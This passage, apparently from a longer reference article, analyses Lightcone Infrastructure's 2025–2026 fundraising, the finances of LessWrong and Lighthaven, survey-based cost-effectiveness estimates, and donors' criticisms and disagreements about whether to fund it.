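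Habryka estimated that Lightcone needed at least $1.4M to survive. If it raised only that, it would borrow against the house next door, adding about $70,000 a year in interest and probably another $30,000 to $50,000 a year in rent lost because of the lender's conditions. If it raised less and had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to close Lightcone and begin selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a safe home for LessWrong's content but did not expect to run the site himself on a much smaller budget.

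SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6M that other donors gave, up to a maximum of $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, but Tallinn was still withholding half of Lightcone's SFF money, which halved the rate. The match was part of a new programme in which SFF commits money that a charity receives only if it raises enough elsewhere. SFF wanted its grantees to rely on more donors, and its software gave a higher rating to applicants who took some of their funding this way.

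SFF's record fits this explanation. It lists a $500,000 matching pledge and a $150,000 advance, which total $650,000, or 25% of $2.6M. If the advance also counted towards the match, half of that total is the $325,000 that Lightcone advertised.

Because Lightcone counted the match towards its fundraising total, it needed about $1.24M from other donors to reach $1.4M and about $1.78M to reach $2M. If donors gave just enough to earn the whole match, the total would be $2.925M, slightly below the $3M goal. Habryka said that meeting the goal would bring Lightcone very close to receiving SFF's recommendations in full again. Half of the $1,311,000 covers only about half of the $1.29M Tallinn was recovering, so earlier grants must already have covered much of the rest.

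The 2026 budget also depended on replacing Lighthaven's largest known tenant. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had rented the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2M, more than a third of the year's revenue. It was moving to its own space for its next summer programme. Habryka nevertheless forecast that revenue would rise by $100,000 to $200,000. If MATS rented nothing in 2026, Lightcone would need $1.3M to $1.4M more from other clients to meet that forecast.

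That is a lot to find in a year, but MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, and its departure left five months free for other bookings. Lightcone also had some room to raise prices. For organisations it knew well, it had been estimating the extra cost of hosting an event, asking the organisers how much they would pay at most, and charging the midpoint between the two. Habryka thought that losing MATS would eventually increase revenue, though probably not within 2026.

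### What the appeal raised

Scott Alexander recommended the appeal to his readers in *Open Thread 413*. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure had raised $1,457,155 of its $2M goal on Every.org. By August it had added only $1,200, so the drive had effectively ended. The site listed 69 supporters, an average of about $21,000 each, which suggests that a few large gifts made up most of the total.

The donations on Every.org were enough to clear the $1.4M minimum. If SFF matched all of them, the total would be about $1.64M. But Every.org was only one way to give. Lightcone directed German, Swiss and British donors to other services and invited people with large cryptocurrency gifts or unusual assets to contact Habryka. In the previous round it had received shares in a private company, which it expected to sell during 2025. Such gifts could have taken the appeal past $2M, but it is unclear whether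 they did.

Lightcone survived the year, and in the summer of 2026 it launched Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that builds on the ideas behind SFF's software. Donors can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* puts the fees at 5% of the money distributed, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. It also reports that the first round of grants is complete.

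Habryka expected donors to distribute $15M to $25M in the first round and hoped to hold a similar round every three months. A 3% fee would bring Lightcone $450,000 to $750,000 per round, or $1.8M to $3M a year. Lightcone was trying to raise $3M from the public. Actual fee income will be lower because the largest donors pay reduced fees, and it must also cover legal checks and the work of sending out grants.

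Habryka named Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as two of the largest funders expected in the first round, although any funder could withdraw before it closed. If Moskovitz took part, he used Lightcone's services two years after Good Ventures stopped giving it grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, where Habryka has worked as a manager, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Lightcone runs, each planned to distribute about $2M through the platform. At the full rate, each would pay Lightcone about $60,000, so the new income also creates conflicts of interest.

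Habryka had also hoped for a surge of donations from employees of the AI company Anthropic. In December 2025 he gave the company about a 35% chance of going public in 2026. He thought its staff might be trying to give away more than $5B a year by the end of 2026, though only about half of that would reach charities. One reader asked whether these donors might soon cover all of Lightcone's needs, since it would be sad to let Lightcone close just before they arrived. Habryka wanted to help direct the money but admitted that Lightcone's hostility to the big AI companies made it an awkward choice for that role.

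Anthropic has since gone public, as Manifund co-founder Austin Chen noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), but there is no clear sign yet that its employees have become major donors to Lightcone. This is weak evidence either way, because staff at newly listed companies often have to wait months before they can sell their shares. Chen also suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz had much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies could hurt both Lightcone's main existing funder and the new donors it hopes to attract.

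Lightcone does not appear to have opened a public appeal for 2027 by the start of December 2026, around the time of year when it launched the previous two. In *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) focused his yearly advice to donors on Lightcone Commons. A year earlier, he had named Lightcone itself as the best place to give.

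## Whether Lightcone is a good use of donations

Habryka believes no organisation did more per dollar to reduce the risk from AI in the five years before his late-2024 appeal, though he admitted he could not be confident of that. His case rests mainly on LessWrong. Many people who work on AI safety learned the subject there, and much of the field's research first appeared there or on the AI Alignment Forum. He also thinks ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. The best evidence from outside Lightcone is two Open Philanthropy surveys of people it thought were doing valuable work in its priority fields.

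### What Open Philanthropy's surveys found

Open Philanthropy asked these people which organisations, programmes and individuals had drawn them into the field or made them more effective. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy weighted each person's answers by how much good it expected their work to do, then compared the total with what each organisation had spent. By this measure, LessWrong spent $46 per "impact point", the careers charity 80,000 Hours spent $88, and CFAR, Lightcone's parent at the time, spent $273. Only SPARC, a summer programme for gifted teenagers, did better than LessWrong, at $9, but volunteers do most of its work and the estimate did not assign a dollar value to their time. The published ranking is incomplete, partly because Open Philanthropy favoured organisations whose budgets were easy to obtain.

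For 2023, Open Philanthropy shared only how many times respondents put each item among their four most important influences. Habryka divided these counts by rough budgets for 2020 to early 2023, a calculation he called "an abuse of numbers". His published results imply slightly different periods: about 3.25 years for 80,000 Hours, 3.5 for Lightcone and 3.6 for university groups. The last column below uses 3.25 years for all of them.

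| | Mentions | Yearly budget | Mentions per $1M, as published | Mentions per $1M, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6M | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5M | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6M | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3M | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The correction increases Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours from about 6% to 15%. But the lead would disappear if 80,000 Hours had actually spent $5.2M a year instead of $6M. Habryka concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best options, which is about as much as the figures can support. The figures also cover a period before Lighthaven was running as a venue, so they don't show how valuable it is.

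Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, thought the survey's method broadly made sense and its sample was large enough. He was more worried about who had answered, because Open Philanthropy had invited people who ended up doing promising work and so mostly reached those the community had helped. The survey did ask about harm, but Rose doubted that the answers captured it well. He also pointed out that someone could accept that important discussions happen on LessWrong and still think they would go better on another site.

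Rose nevertheless thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety, and that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options for donating. His opinion deserves some weight because he knew the data and said he felt no personal debt to LessWrong. But it is about the websites, as he had no strong view of Lightcone's other projects.

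### What Lighthaven is worth to its clients

Habryka estimated Lighthaven's value to its clients from the rent they paid. Lighthaven charged organisations it knew well the midpoint between what an event added to its costs and the most the organisers would pay. If an event added $100 in costs and the organisers would pay at most $200, the rent was $150, and the event was worth 1.33 times the rent to them. Clients on average put the value at about twice the added cost, as in this example, so Habryka multiplied all of Lighthaven's revenue by 1.33. He argued that if the result exceeds what the campus costs, anyone who would fund the organisations that meet there should be willing to fund Lighthaven.

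Lighthaven failed this test in 2024 and passed it in 2025. In 2024 its revenue of $1.8M implies $2.4M of value, against costs of $2.6M, but the campus was out of use for a good part of that year. In 2025 its revenue of $3.2M implies about $4.3M of value, against costs of $3.6M.

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka also mistakenly treated 1.33 as a rough multiplier on donations to Lighthaven. That figure is the ratio of an event's value to its rent, which clients pay. A better multiplier is the clients' gain beyond the rent divided by the shortfall that donations cover. In 2025 clients gained about $1.1M and donors paid $0.4M, or roughly $2.70 of benefit per dollar donated. In 2024 the gain was $0.6M and the shortfall $0.8M, or about 75 cents per dollar.

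These results are sensitive to the price. Lightcone has since moved towards ordinary negotiation, and if it now charges $175 in the example above, the value would be only 1.14 times the rent. At that ratio, the value based on 2025 revenue would be about $3.7M, barely more than the costs. But clients had a reason to understate the most they would pay, and many raised their estimates after their events.

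The estimate leaves out both the roughly $3M of grants that went into the renovation and any good or harm the events do beyond their value to the organisers. Supporters value Lighthaven mainly for that good. Habryka guesses that about 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area in 2025 took place at Lighthaven's events, but nobody can check that figure.

### Funders who approve but cannot pay

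When a charity is short of money, donors normally wonder whether better-informed funders looked at it and declined. Habryka argues that this worry is misplaced for Lightcone, because its former funders still rate its work highly and stopped funding it for other reasons. If he is right, Lightcone is an unusually good opportunity, because the funders who would normally have funded it cannot.

The argument is strong for LessWrong, which Rose publicly endorsed after the funding ended, but weaker for the rest of Lightcone's work, most of which Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding in 2023. A funder's approval also does not show that Lightcone is a better choice than the other options open to a particular donor.

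Several well-informed people have backed Lightcone too, though many have ties to it. Zvi Mowshowitz made it his top choice in 2024. He disclosed that he sat on CFAR's board, published on LessWrong, had attended events at Lighthaven and had long known everyone involved, but he still thought that losing LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or Lighthaven would be a serious and avoidable mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo had just begun working with Lightcone on his research group's website when he donated. Most people who know Lightcone's work well have used it, so an informed judge with no connection to it is hard to find.

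### A better use for the money

Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, thought Lightcone had high expected value and could make good use of more money, but he preferred to fund policy work. He illustrated why with invented numbers. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work, worth one point each on average, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, then supporting Lightcone is worth two points. He assigned five points to supporting well-chosen policy work.

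In Dickens's example, Lightcone would have to improve every kind of work by 50% to match policy work. If one of the ten kinds is policy work worth five points, Lightcone's total rises to 2.8, which is still well short. The conclusion therefore depends on how much better policy work is than the average project and how much Lightcone improves everything else.

Lightcone can reply that it also influences policy. It built the website for *AI 2027*. Lightcone reported that the site had over 9 million views and that the US vice president was among its readers. Visitors spent about 745,000 hours on the site in 2025, compared with the roughly 579,000 hours that 80,000 Hours counted for its own material in its latest report. Habryka reasoned that anyone who thinks 80,000 Hours is worth its $15M budget should value *AI 2027* at least as highly. He gave Lightcone 30% of the credit, or $4.5M, which is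 more than twice what it needs from donors in a year. The *AI 2027* team put Lightcone's share closer to 15%, which would be about $2.25M. Both estimates are based on how much attention the site received, and Habryka stressed that it was far from obvious the attention did good.

### What LessWrong should cost

In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) argued that LessWrong should not need many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and suggested relying more on volunteers and on engineers in countries with lower salaries. Another user thought a site of LessWrong's size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of the budget.

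In the late-2024 budget, LessWrong's servers cost about $120,000 a year, and the equivalent of about four staff cost about another $800,000. Habryka put the minimum for a skeleton crew at $300,000. He accepted that the site could stay online for much less than it spends, but he expected that it would then slowly die within three or four years. He pointed to the original LessWrong, which had moderators, working servers and bug fixes but little new development, and whose users left surprisingly quickly.

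That is one example, and Yudkowsky's departure may have mattered as much as the ageing software. But moderation work has clearly grown. New submissions, many of them AI-generated, more than tripled in 2025, and Lightcone's new tools cut the time needed to process them by about 40%. The case for other development is less clear. Lightcone spent about eight months of staff time that year rebuilding the site's code, a decision that divided its staff.

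A commenter made a similar complaint about pay in 2024, noting that Lightcone had budgeted $1.4M for six core staff, or about $230,000 each, and suggesting that it halve their salaries during the emergency. Habryka replied that Lightcone had already done so for the previous six to eight months. He had given up his own salary and had donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023. The $230,000 also included payroll taxes, insurance, food and office space, and actual salaries averaged about 20% less.

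Lightcone's normal policy is to pay about 70% of what it is confident a person could earn in industry. Habryka did not think he could keep his staff for long at half that level, or 35%. By late 2025 Lightcone had not raised salaries for years, and pay had fallen below the 70%. Such pay is a good answer to the charge that staff live comfortably on donations. It does not show that Lightcone needs people who could earn so much elsewhere, and a donor who only wants LessWrong kept online may reasonably doubt that it does. Lightcone has few other places to save, since it cannot cut the interest on the Lighthaven loan.

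### Events with AI companies

Samin objected mainly to who may use Lighthaven. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken there at a conference run by another organisation. Habryka had also said he would rent the campus to AI companies, even if they used it to recruit people to make AI more powerful, perhaps for a higher price. Samin knew donors who regretted their gifts when they heard this. They had given to a venue whose stated purpose is to improve humanity's long-term future, and they thought they were now subsidising an ordinary conference business.

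Habryka rejected that description. Lightcone looks for clients whose work it values, and he said it would charge others a premium based on the harm it expects. He would probably give Google DeepMind's safety team a discount and charge Anthropic's safety team slightly extra. He mentioned charging three or four times the usual cost, or more, for an event that mainly helped a company build more powerful AI. He did not want to drop a conference for inviting Altman, whom many people have good reason to talk to, and he thought that banning speakers he disagreed with would make everyone around him conform.

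Samin then quoted Habryka saying in 2024 that he would rent to AI companies for "a fair price (and maybe somewhat more as a tax)". Habryka said the policy had not changed. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier remark could cover safety teams as well as recruiters, but a donor reading it in 2024 would not have expected a fourfold price.

Habryka also argued that a high enough price would cost an AI company more than it gained, so even someone firmly opposed to helping these companies should welcome the deal. This is unconvincing, because a company will normally refuse a price that exceeds the benefit it expects, so such a price amounts to a ban. If the company accepts, it probably gains something, and the deal is worthwhile only if Lightcone can do more good with the money than the event does harm. Donors will differ on whether to accept that trade, and a published policy with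 example prices would let them decide before they give.

Samin also objected to how Habryka treats sensitive information. He had told Habryka about another group's plans and only afterwards asked him not to use them against that group. Habryka declined because he would not have agreed to such a broad restriction beforehand, though he said he usually honours late requests for ordinary secrecy. Anyone sharing sensitive information with Habryka would do better to agree terms first, but the dispute has little bearing on what a donation achieves.

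LessWrong's users have more reason to care about their private messages, and Samin asked Lightcone to protect these with a clear policy. Habryka said staff read them only when someone in the conversation reports it as spam. He acknowledged that message text sometimes ends up in error logs and that Lightcone has no special safeguards against this.

### Where donors disagree

Much of the disagreement is about the value of additional donations. Rose guessed that returns on LessWrong diminish three to ten times more steeply than for many other grantees, because users write most of the content for free, though he called the number "very made-up". LessWrong's advantage over 80,000 Hours in the 2020 survey was less than twofold, so even the low end of his range could reverse the ranking for additional money. Ryan Greenblatt donated, but he also thought that donations beyond the roughly $3M Lightcone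 needed in 2024 were probably worse than some alternatives.

These doubts apply less to money that keeps Lightcone open. A donor who prevents a closure preserves everything LessWrong does, instead of paying for a few new features. But one donor in 2024 suspected that wealthy supporters would always step in to prevent bankruptcy. If so, a small gift mostly saves those supporters money. Smaller donors therefore have the strongest case for giving when Lightcone is close to the minimum it needs to survive and no large donor has come forward.

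Many donors also want to fund only half of Lightcone. The user Czynski would gladly have recommended Lighthaven but thought LessWrong might do harm by drawing writers away from independent blogs and encouraging groupthink through its voting system. Another user tested the claim about blogs using comment counts from Mowshowitz's blog. The blog received 284 comments over three months in 2017, before the new LessWrong opened, and 259 over two months in 2020, when his posts also attracted an even larger discussion on LessWrong. This is weak evidence against Czynski's claim, because it comes from a single blogger who was becoming more popular.

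Other donors wanted the reverse, since they used LessWrong and worried that Lighthaven's debts would shut it down. Their worry is reasonable, because Habryka's plan for closing Lightcone would also end his work on LessWrong, though the forum has no mortgage of its own. Splitting Lightcone into separate organisations would protect the forum from the loan and let donors choose which to fund. But it would also divide a small team that moves between projects, and end any hope of Lighthaven's profits paying for LessWrong. The case for splitting is stronger now than in 2024, when Habryka expected those profits soon.

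Earmarking a gift for LessWrong is no substitute for a split. LessWrong costs over $1M a year, so if donors earmark $500,000 for it, Lightcone can move $500,000 of its other money elsewhere and still spend what it had planned on each project. Habryka makes this point himself, and says he takes donors' preferences into account but will not promise to avoid new projects.

It is even harder to say whether Lightcone's influence is good. Kokotajlo admired its honesty and thought it might turn out to have prevented human extinction. He also thought governments might take the danger less seriously if they associated it with "nerdy weirdos" instead of eminent professors, in which case the world might have been better off without LessWrong. Habryka has written that the harm done by the wider community is probably comparable to the good, and that he does not know which is greater. He cites LessWrong's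 influence on AI companies as evidence of its importance, but he also regards what those companies are building as extremely dangerous. Someone who thinks LessWrong helped create those companies could accept every figure in the surveys and still refuse to donate.

Habryka wants to limit how much power donors have over Lightcone. He regrets relying so heavily on Open Philanthropy. He also does not want more than about 40% to 50% of Lightcone's money to come from employees of the leading AI companies, with an exception for DeepMind's safety staff. He fears that these donors would have similar opinions and might all withdraw if Lightcone criticised their employers.

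One individual donor who had given $100,000 in the previous round gave nothing in late 2025. He valued LessWrong but was unenthusiastic about Lightcone's newer campaigns to influence public opinion, including its website for a report on reforming the Democratic Party. He wanted one or two people to maintain LessWrong, someone else to take over Lighthaven, and the rest of the team to start something new.
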